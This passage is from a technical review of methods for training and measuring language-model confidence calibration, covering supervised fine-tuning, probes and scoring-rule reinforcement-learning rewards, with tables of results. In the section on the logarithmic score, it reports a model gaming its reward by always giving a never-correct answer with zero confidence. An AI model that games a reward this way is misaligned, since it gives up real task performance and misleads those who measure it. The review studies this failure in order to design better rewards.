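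They trained the 175-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 of these examples, then tested it on two other kinds of arithmetic. Some questions had several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", and the rest involved multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained P(True) on right-or-wrong labels from the same types of problem. The table gives scores in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins with equal numbers of answers.

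| Confidence | Several answers, Brier score | Several answers, calibration error | Multiplication and division, Brier score | Multiplication and division, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| P(True), after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Token probability, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| One fixed value for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

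Verbalized confidence was clearly best on questions with several answers. GPT-3 was much more accurate on these than on the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%, and the trained model was still underconfident on them. On multiplication and division, verbalized confidence had a Brier score no better than that of a fixed confidence value, and its calibration error was more than twice as high. The paper describes calibration as generalizing reasonably well to both sets, but the multiplication and division results give little support for this.

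The model may partly have learned which questions are hard. A simple predictor that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 29.7 on questions with several answers and 17.7 on multiplication and division. In the same comparison, the model's verbalized confidence scored 29.0 and 12.7, so its advantage was small on the first set and larger on the second. The paper's main results give different scores for verbalized confidence.

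Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training. Fifty examples cover only a few types of problem, so Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already contained information about its accuracy and mainly had to learn how to express it.

### How many graded answers a developer needs

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used right-or-wrong labels on a wider range of subjects. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned version of each on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. They then tested the models on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and with the options removed, so that the models had to write their own answers.

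The study's best method used LoRA to train models to choose between tokens for "no" and "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to outperform simpler methods, including prompting and sampling. More examples helped further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

The researchers also added a KL penalty to keep the trained model's predictions close to the original model's. The penalty reduced average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Without it, the model ranked answers almost as well but its probabilities were much less accurate, so training directly on correctness with a proper loss did not guarantee calibration on new questions.

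A probe on the unchanged model beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions but did much worse on written answers. One possible reason is that Kapoor and colleagues probed only the last layer, where Kale's probes were often less well calibrated than in the middle layers.

This method needs one set of weights for answering and another for judging the answer, so the answers themselves sound no less certain.

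### Whether the training carries over to new subjects

Training on graded answers carried over to new subjects. The training data contained almost no social science questions, but the confidence estimates were about as good there as in other parts of MMLU. Models trained on multiple-choice questions were also useful on written answers, and vice versa, although moving from multiple choice to written answers was harder. On questions without a known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than untrained models that were asked whether an answer was true.

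Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only which topics were difficult. They kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting models performed about as well as the probe but significantly worse than models trained on the real answers. Difficulty therefore explains part of the improvement, and the rest depends on the answer.

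The training did not depend on information that only the answering model has. Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right. A developer could therefore train an open model to estimate the reliability of a different model, including a commercial one whose activations are hidden.

The evidence from Lin and colleagues is narrower, because both their test sets contained arithmetic and they did not try subjects such as history or biology. Kadavath and colleagues also saw trained confidence fail on a text-completion task unlike the training data. A varied set of graded questions seems to help, but developers still need to test calibration on each new kind of task.

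### Confidence in long answers

A single number is not enough for a biography or a medical explanation that makes many claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) therefore defines calibration by what a reader can predict after reading the text. Given a question x and a text z, a reader f assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

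P(the reader's preferred answer is right | the reader gives it probability p) = p

for every p. Other standard definitions of calibration can be applied to the reader's forecasts in the same way.

Suppose a biography says that a painter was "probably" born in Vienna, and a reader takes this to mean 80%. If 80% of the forecasts this reader makes at that confidence are right, the text is calibrated for that reader. Another reader might take "probably" to mean 60% and be underconfident. The definition therefore fits how people use hedges, but whether a text counts as calibrated depends on which reader the developer chooses.

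A reader could also make a calibrated but uninformative forecast from a text that omits the painter's birthplace. A proper scoring rule penalizes this, because a calibrated 80% forecast scores better than a calibrated 25% forecast. The paper uses such rules as its training objective.

People respond to better confidence estimates. Kapoor and colleagues had 181 participants take a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. The participants agreed with the model more often when a trained estimate was high, but they largely ignored random numbers. The estimates helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy. The researchers call this result preliminary.

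### Fine-tuning aligned models on exam questions

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence they attribute to preference collapse. They start from a model that has already had preference training and train it on questions from the subjects where it will be used. Their full loss is

L = L_SFT + λ L_ECE

They use two versions of L_SFT. The first is the ordinary loss on the correct letter y given question x:

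L₁ = −log π(y | x)

The second adds the loss on every token of the question after the first, which trains the model to predict the question text as well:

L₂ = −log π(y | x) − Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L_ECE is the squared difference between the model's probabilities for the options and a set of target probabilities. To set the targets, the researchers sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest probability. If the model is right on 75% of the questions in the bin from 0.9 to 1, the target for its preferred option in that bin is 0.75. They divide the remaining 0.25 among the other options. After each round of training, they sort the questions and calculate the targets again.

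This ECE term measures accuracy on the training questions, which the model can memorize. If accuracy on them rises to 100%, the target confidence rises to 1, even if the model is often wrong on new questions.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses L₁, and the regularized version (RCFT) uses L₂. The published CFT results are for λ = 0, because adding the ECE term made little difference. CFT as tested was therefore ordinary SFT on exam questions paired with their correct answer letters. RCFT used λ = 1.

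The researchers trained four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sets and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. Each cell gives ECE for the chosen option, first on the questions from the training sources and then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model and alignment method | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
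|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu version (DPO) | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |
| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |

The paper labels Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes only fine-tuning on user-shared conversations. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing several DPO models with each other than for comparing DPO with RLHF.

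CFT reduced ECE for every model on both tests, but its advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On ARC-Challenge, CFT was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, but not for Llama or Vicuna. When the researchers measured calibration over all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better than CFT for every model on the first test. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, temperatures fitted on similar questions brought ECE about as low as CFT did here, though on a different mix of questions.

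Unlike temperature scaling, CFT can change which answer a model chooses. The next table gives accuracy on the same two tests.

| Model | Before | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu version | 0.623 / 0.781 | 0.641 / 0.800 | 0.834 / 0.799 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.621 / 0.664 | 0.661 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.710 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 / 0.757 | 0.651 / 0.786 | 0.830 / 0.777 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.434 / 0.523 | 0.448 / 0.617 | 0.602 / 0.604 |

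Training also largely preserved the models' general quality as assistants. When GPT-4 compared responses from each CFT model with those from the original, it preferred the CFT model in 46% to 62% of cases.

### The calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with an accuracy threshold, a*, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can have while its ECE is zero. Below a*, a model is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. Above a*, it is in the non-calibratable regime, where its ECE must be greater than zero.

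To derive bounds, they compare a model's option probabilities with those of the ideal model at the threshold and call the average difference the target calibration error (TCE). They prove that ECE over all options is never greater than TCE. For any accuracy a, there is a model with

TCE ≤ 2 × |a* − a|

and every model with that accuracy has a TCE of at least C × |a* − a| for some positive constant C. If a* is 60%, for example, some model with 50% accuracy has a TCE of at most 0.2. A badly trained model can have a much larger error.

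By this account, CFT keeps the models below the threshold and RCFT takes them past it. Moving from CFT to RCFT raised accuracy on the first test by 15 to 19 percentage points but worsened calibration, raising ECE for every model. Using L₂ without the ECE term gave about 90% accuracy and poor calibration. Using only the ECE term reduced ECE almost to zero, but accuracy was only 25%, no better than guessing.

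However, such a threshold probably does not exist below the highest accuracy a model can reach. Giving every chosen option a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy brings ECE for that option to zero without changing any answers. A network that can learn to do this can be calibrated at any accuracy it can reach, which leaves no models above the threshold. The paper also gives no way to calculate a* for a real model, so the regime has to be inferred from the results.

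Overfitting is a simpler explanation for the trade-off. RCFT's large accuracy gain disappeared on ARC-Challenge, where RCFT did about as well as CFT or slightly worse. The extra training seems to have taught the models something specific to the three training sets, and a model that fits its training questions too closely is also likely to become overconfident.

### Evidence that ordinary SFT can harm confidence

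*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes confidence in written outputs. The researchers trained six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen2.5 14B, on translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and GSM8K mathematics. They measured 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities, agreement between samples or both, for a total of 216 combinations of task, model and score.

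They did not measure ECE, because a translation is rarely just right or wrong. They used the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures ranking. An evaluator discards the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

PRR = (A for the confidence score − A for a random order) / (A for a perfect order − A for a random order)

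A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a ranking worse than random is negative.

After SFT, PRR fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant. PRR also fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, so a confidence score that worked at one checkpoint might be much less useful at the next.

The near-even split is misleading because some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, are high when a model is uncertain, and the paper did not reverse them. A better ranking therefore raises PRR for token probability but lowers it for entropy. With token probability alone, SFT improved the ranking in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five falls in PRR were on GSM8K, and these were large, between 0.26 and 0.47.

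The clearer evidence of harm is that average token probability, the measure of confidence, rose with more epochs for most outputs, whether or not their quality improved. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident but gave a worse answer on 51% of the reading-comprehension questions, and became less confident but gave a better answer on 12%. However, Flan-T5 Base, a small Google model, became less confident on 80% of translations while their quality improved.

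Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied verbalized confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, which the model could not have known, then tested its stated confidence on TruthfulQA. Their method, FINCH, keeps the usual SFT loss but changes the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the model's weights. They prove that the increase in loss on older tasks from one update is at most

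C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. FINCH therefore makes η proportional to 1/√L, up to a maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Unfamiliar facts usually have a high loss, so the model learns them in smaller steps at first.

The table shows changes in percentage points from the original model, except for accuracy on the new facts. A higher Brier score is worse.

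| Training | Accuracy on new facts (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 83.5 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| SFT with LoRA | 82.3 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

Prashant and colleagues conclude that FINCH preserves calibration better than standard SFT, but the Brier score also worsens when a model gives more wrong answers. If a model stated 90% confidence in every answer before and after training, each percentage point of lost accuracy would add 0.8 points to its Brier score. On that assumption, and if accuracy in the confidence test fell as shown in the table, lost accuracy would account for 11.1 of the 14.7 points added under standard SFT but only 2.1 of the 9.1 added under FINCH. FINCH clearly protected accuracy, but these results do not show that it protected calibration. An ECE or the models' average confidence would help determine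 whether it did.

### Why a proper loss does not prevent the harm

Cross-entropy rewards calibration on the training text, so the result depends on what that text contains. Training on narrow data leaves confidence on other subjects almost unconstrained. In He and colleagues' experiment, training Llama on an easy word-matching task made it overconfident on MMLU. CFT improved calibration with the same kind of loss, applied to correct answer letters, but its training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions or from similar ones. Its starting models were also overconfident, which left more room for improvement.

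Training for repeated epochs can make a model overfit, as the older image classifiers did. A model that has memorized its training examples answers all of them correctly, so a confidence of 1 minimizes the training loss, even if the model answers only 70% of new questions correctly.

Training on answers the model already knows can also make it overconfident. Take a group of two-option questions on which a calibrated model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8. When that answer is right, the loss pushes its log-odds up with a strength of 0.2. When it is wrong, the loss pushes them down with a strength of 0.8. Over the whole group, the average push is

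0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

If the training set contains only questions the model gets right, nothing pushes confidence down, so it keeps rising. This fits the finding in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) that data the model already knows, which are common in real fine-tuning sets, cause overconfidence. That paper tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and proposed adjusting training as it runs, based on what the model already knows.

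Training a model on answers it does not know may also teach it to give definite answers to other questions it cannot answer. Nothing in a model's earlier training could help it predict an invented author's birthplace, so it can only memorize the answer, and the examples show a definite answer where the model should have been uncertain. The results on invented authors are consistent with this, but Prashant and colleagues did not train a matching model on familiar facts, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from the effects of narrow data and repeated training.

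## Trials of rewards built on scoring rules

Supervised training teaches confidence from a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers a model gives. Several research groups have therefore made the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. PPO-C did this for preference training, but its reward was linear in the stated confidence and so favoured extreme values. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct.

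### Adding a Brier penalty to the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

Right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong answers between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier penalty, which comes to

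p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the model states q = p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model gives "Jefferson" a 70% chance of being right and "Monroe" 30%. Answering "Jefferson" at 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and at 100% confidence it earns 0.40. Answering "Monroe" at 30% earns 0.09. Under the usual RLVR reward, "Jefferson" earns 0.7 on average, whatever confidence the model states.

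The balance between the two terms matters. If a right answer earned only 0.5 before the penalty, an honest model would earn p² − 0.5p, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and wrong. An honest model's expected reward never falls as p rises if

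S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is just enough.

### Why the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails this condition. Its left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. With λ = 1, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

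| Chance of being right | Brier version | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic version, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a lower expected reward than a certainly wrong answer given zero confidence. Both versions reward honest confidence in a given answer, but only the Brier version also gives the highest expected reward to the answer most likely to be right. Increasing λ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At λ = 5, the expected reward still falls as p, the chance of being right, rises from 0 to about 0.7%, and only then starts to increase.

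Damani and colleagues showed the failure on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and report zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0. With the Brier reward, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

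The logarithmic reward does not cause this collapse in every training run. The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier reward. The artificial task offered a ready-made wrong answer, which probably made the trick easier to discover.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

The main experiment used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and one of them from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They tested it on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six new datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

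For comparison, they trained a second model with RLVR and estimated its confidence in several ways. They trained two separate 7-billion-parameter classifiers, one with a logarithmic loss and one with a squared loss, to predict from the question, reasoning and answer whether the answer was correct. They also trained a linear probe to predict this from the RLVR model's last-layer activations.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks accuracy | New tasks ECE | New tasks AUROC |
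|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, classifier with logarithmic loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, classifier with squared loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
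| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated ECE on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also lowered the Brier score from 0.37 with RLVR to 0.21. Most of this improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence, since a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score about 0.235. The RLVR model's token probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. The RLVR model therefore still contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not express.

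RLCR's advantage is clearer on the new tasks, where it had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC. RLVR made stated confidence worse there than in the base model. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more general habits when it has to keep adjusting its confidence to its own changing accuracy, whereas the classifiers learned from a finished model's answers. They did not test this explanation directly.

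An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and it is an average over question sets with different results. The RLVR model always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty. Adding the same request to the RLVR model's prompt reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the new tasks. When told to leave the analysis out, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the new tasks, so the reward was responsible for most of the improvement. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average HotpotQA response from 249 tokens to 113.

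The other rewards tested were less effective. Training on the Brier penalty alone, starting from the RLVR model, produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as one would expect without a reward for correct answers. Applying that penalty only to the analysis and confidence kept accuracy at 62.0% but gave an AUROC of 0.53. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining left an ECE of 0.31. Like a benchmark with a single threshold, such a reward trains a model to judge whether its confidence is above 50%, but not how far above.

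RLCR also worked on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy stayed near 73%. A classifier matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). A short SFT stage on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. One extra line in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

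On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. The difference was smaller with Qwen3-8B (0.23 compared with 0.36), which most of the later work uses.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the confidence separately

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that a joint reward improves calibration but lowers accuracy. On the paper's five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was right 60.4% of the time after GRPO and 56.5% after RLCR. About three-quarters of this drop came from the two AIME competition sets, which have only 30 problems each. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the difference was 0.2 points.

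The paper's alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), uses the same model for both jobs but gives different rewards to different tokens. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive

−|q − t|

where the target t is halfway between the correctness of this response and the share of right responses among the eight sampled for the question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one. The average target is 0.75, which equals the accuracy, but right answers still get higher targets than wrong ones.

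| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy and had about the same ECE as RLCR. On the sets with complete results, its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's did, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500. Asking the GRPO model for its confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. The request may therefore explain part of RLCR's lower accuracy, but not all of it, because DCPO states a confidence too. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-14B. Accuracy averaged over the five sets was 64.3% after GRPO, 59.8% after RLCR and 64.5% after DCPO.

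The paper's theory of the confidence reward assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but absolute error is not proper. In the example with six right responses, a model that could not tell which ones were right would do best by always stating 0.875 rather than 0.75. Using only the group's accuracy as the target would remove this incentive to overstate confidence. That version had the lowest ECE on MATH-500, at 0.038, but an ECE of 0.433 on AIME 2025. It may have learned how hard the training problems were without learning to recognize its own mistakes on harder ones.

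### How objectives can conflict and share an optimum

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, which are the directions in which training changes the weights to improve each. The proof applies to a model that is overconfident on a question and tends to state higher confidence when its answer is correct. Training the model to answer correctly more often then raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it.

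Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right, with a stated confidence of 0.9, and the other half are wrong, with a stated confidence of 0.7. Accuracy is 0.50 and average confidence is 0.80. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82. Calibration is then worse when measured against a fixed target of 0.50.

This is consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration. The proof treats the answer and the confidence as separate choices and identifies the best combination. In training, a small change to the weights can affect both, so two objectives with the same optimum can still favour opposite changes to the current weights.

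The conflict in the paper is narrower than it appears, however. Its calibration objective compares average confidence with the model's current accuracy, but the proof counts only the change in confidence. In the example accuracy has also risen, so the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.22. If the loss is the squared gap, including this change removes the conflict altogether. The inner product the paper uses to compare the gradients becomes

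2 × (confidence − accuracy) × [Var(y) − Cov(y, q)]

When stated confidence lies between 0 and 1, its covariance with correctness cannot exceed the variance of correctness, so this is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict remains if the trainer holds the target fixed during each update.

RLCR also uses a different objective, which compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for right responses and 0.49 for wrong ones, so the Brier term also favours being right. The proof therefore does not show that RLCR's two terms conflict.

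The loss of accuracy may also come from training on hard questions. Suppose all eight sampled responses are wrong, and seven state a confidence of 0.9 while one states 0.1. GRPO with a correctness reward makes no update, because all eight receive the same reward. RLCR gives the cautious response −0.01 and the others −0.81, so training reinforces every token of the cautious response, including its mistaken reasoning. DCPO would reinforce only its stated confidence. Removing the separate rewards lowered DCPO's accuracy by 3.5 points, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

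### Repeating the comparison

Three later papers compared RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B using the same collection of mathematics problems for training. Each paper also proposes its own method:

- Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, add an SFT stage before reinforcement learning.
- Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, read confidence from token probabilities instead of from a written number.
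- Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, train a small separate network to estimate confidence.

The table shows the change in accuracy from training on correctness alone, in percentage points, and the ECE on mathematics.

| Paper | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | −3.9 | +0.4 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
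| Wang and colleagues | +1.2 | +0.5 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | −2.4 | +1.6 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Ni and colleagues | −9.9 | −5.0 | 0.105 | 0.139 |

RLCR reduced accuracy in three of the four comparisons, and DCPO reduced it in one. DCPO preserved accuracy better than RLCR in three of the four, but neither method was consistently better calibrated. RLCR's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of ten points to a small gain, even though the model and the source of the training problems were the same. The prompts, test sets and training settings differed, and they evidently matter a great deal. A joint reward can therefore reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss in one paper is a poor predictor of the loss in another.

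### Confidence values that training never tries

A model can learn only from the confidence values it samples. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and a small Gemma 4 model. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence values for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

They prove that this slows learning. The gradient for a confidence value c has the same form as the one for a whole response under RLVR, with u(c) as the expected reward for stating c and J as the average reward:

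π(c) × (u(c) − J)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.5. If it states 0.5 half the time, the gradient favouring 0.5 is about 0.051. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 0.002, or 25 times weaker. At that rate, about 92% of groups of eight samples would contain no 0.5.

As expected, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, and the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on MinervaMath, a harder set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

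Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sampled 50 responses per question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, they chose an equal number of training examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

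The table shows results on eight mathematics sets and eight sets from other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other subjects accuracy | Other subjects ECE | Other subjects AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
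| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone reduced ECE about as much as RLCR on mathematics, but it worsened the ranking of answers on other subjects. Combining the two gave better calibration and ranking than either alone. CalibSFT also reduced ECE and raised AUROC for DCPO and three other reinforcement-learning methods, on mathematics and other subjects. This is good evidence that the starting range of confidence values limits what a scoring-rule reward can achieve.

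The targets are correct only on average. A model that answers a question correctly 75% of the time, but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, would learn to write 0.875 most of the time and 0.375 otherwise. These numbers average to the true success rate of 0.75, though neither is calibrated on its own. Reinforcement learning with the Brier penalty can then move the model towards 0.75.

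### Replacing the written number with a probability

Writing confidence as a number also adds noise. If a model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time after the same answer, its average of 0.7 may be right, but the variation adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. Fan and colleagues also point out that the reward measures how good the sampled number was, but sampling provides no gradient for how the loss would change if that number were slightly higher or lower.

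Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low. After the answer and an analysis of uncertainty, the confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This is close to P(True), except that the two tokens get their meaning from training. Because c is a smooth function of the model's weights, the researchers can train it directly on the squared error (c − t)². The target t combines the correctness of the response with the group's accuracy, as in DCPO. The answer still receives a correctness reward through GRPO.

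Training then also uses the confidence c to improve the model's answers, giving more weight to responses whose outcomes differ most from c. A confident mistake or an unexpected success therefore changes the model's parameters more. In a run on mathematics, removing this weighting reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%. Removing the written analysis of uncertainty also reduced accuracy but had little effect on calibration.

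CREDO was better calibrated than the other methods on subjects it had not trained on. For models trained on programming and tested on mathematics, average ECE over three runs was 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR, 0.205 with DCPO and 0.335 with GRPO. CREDO also gave finer control over when to abstain, because its stated confidence levels on mathematics allowed 372 different cutoffs, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. When models answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about, accuracy was 98.6% with CREDO and about 95% to 96% with RLCR and DCPO.

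Another test separates the noise in the written number from the effect of training. For models trained with the other methods, the researchers replaced each sampled number with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 for GRPO and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR, while ECE barely changed. Sampling had therefore hidden some of the model's ability to rank its answers, especially after training on correctness alone, but correcting the level of confidence still required training.

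A developer would have to display CREDO's estimate alongside the answer, because the method does not make the text itself more cautious.

### A companion trained on the same responses

CoCal, a method by Ni and colleagues, completely separates answering from predicting whether the answer is correct. It trains the language model with ordinary GRPO and stores the activations and correctness of every response the model samples. A four-layer companion network then learns to predict correctness from the last-layer activations, using a squared-error loss. This network trains on the responses in the order the language model produced them, so its training data include early mistakes that become rare as the model improves.

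CoCal keeps confidence out of the language model's reward, so confidence cannot affect accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, CoCal had an average ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 on mathematics, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR. Agreement among ten samples ranked answers about as well as CoCal did, but it was less well calibrated and required ten times as many responses. CoCal adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 0.37 seconds.

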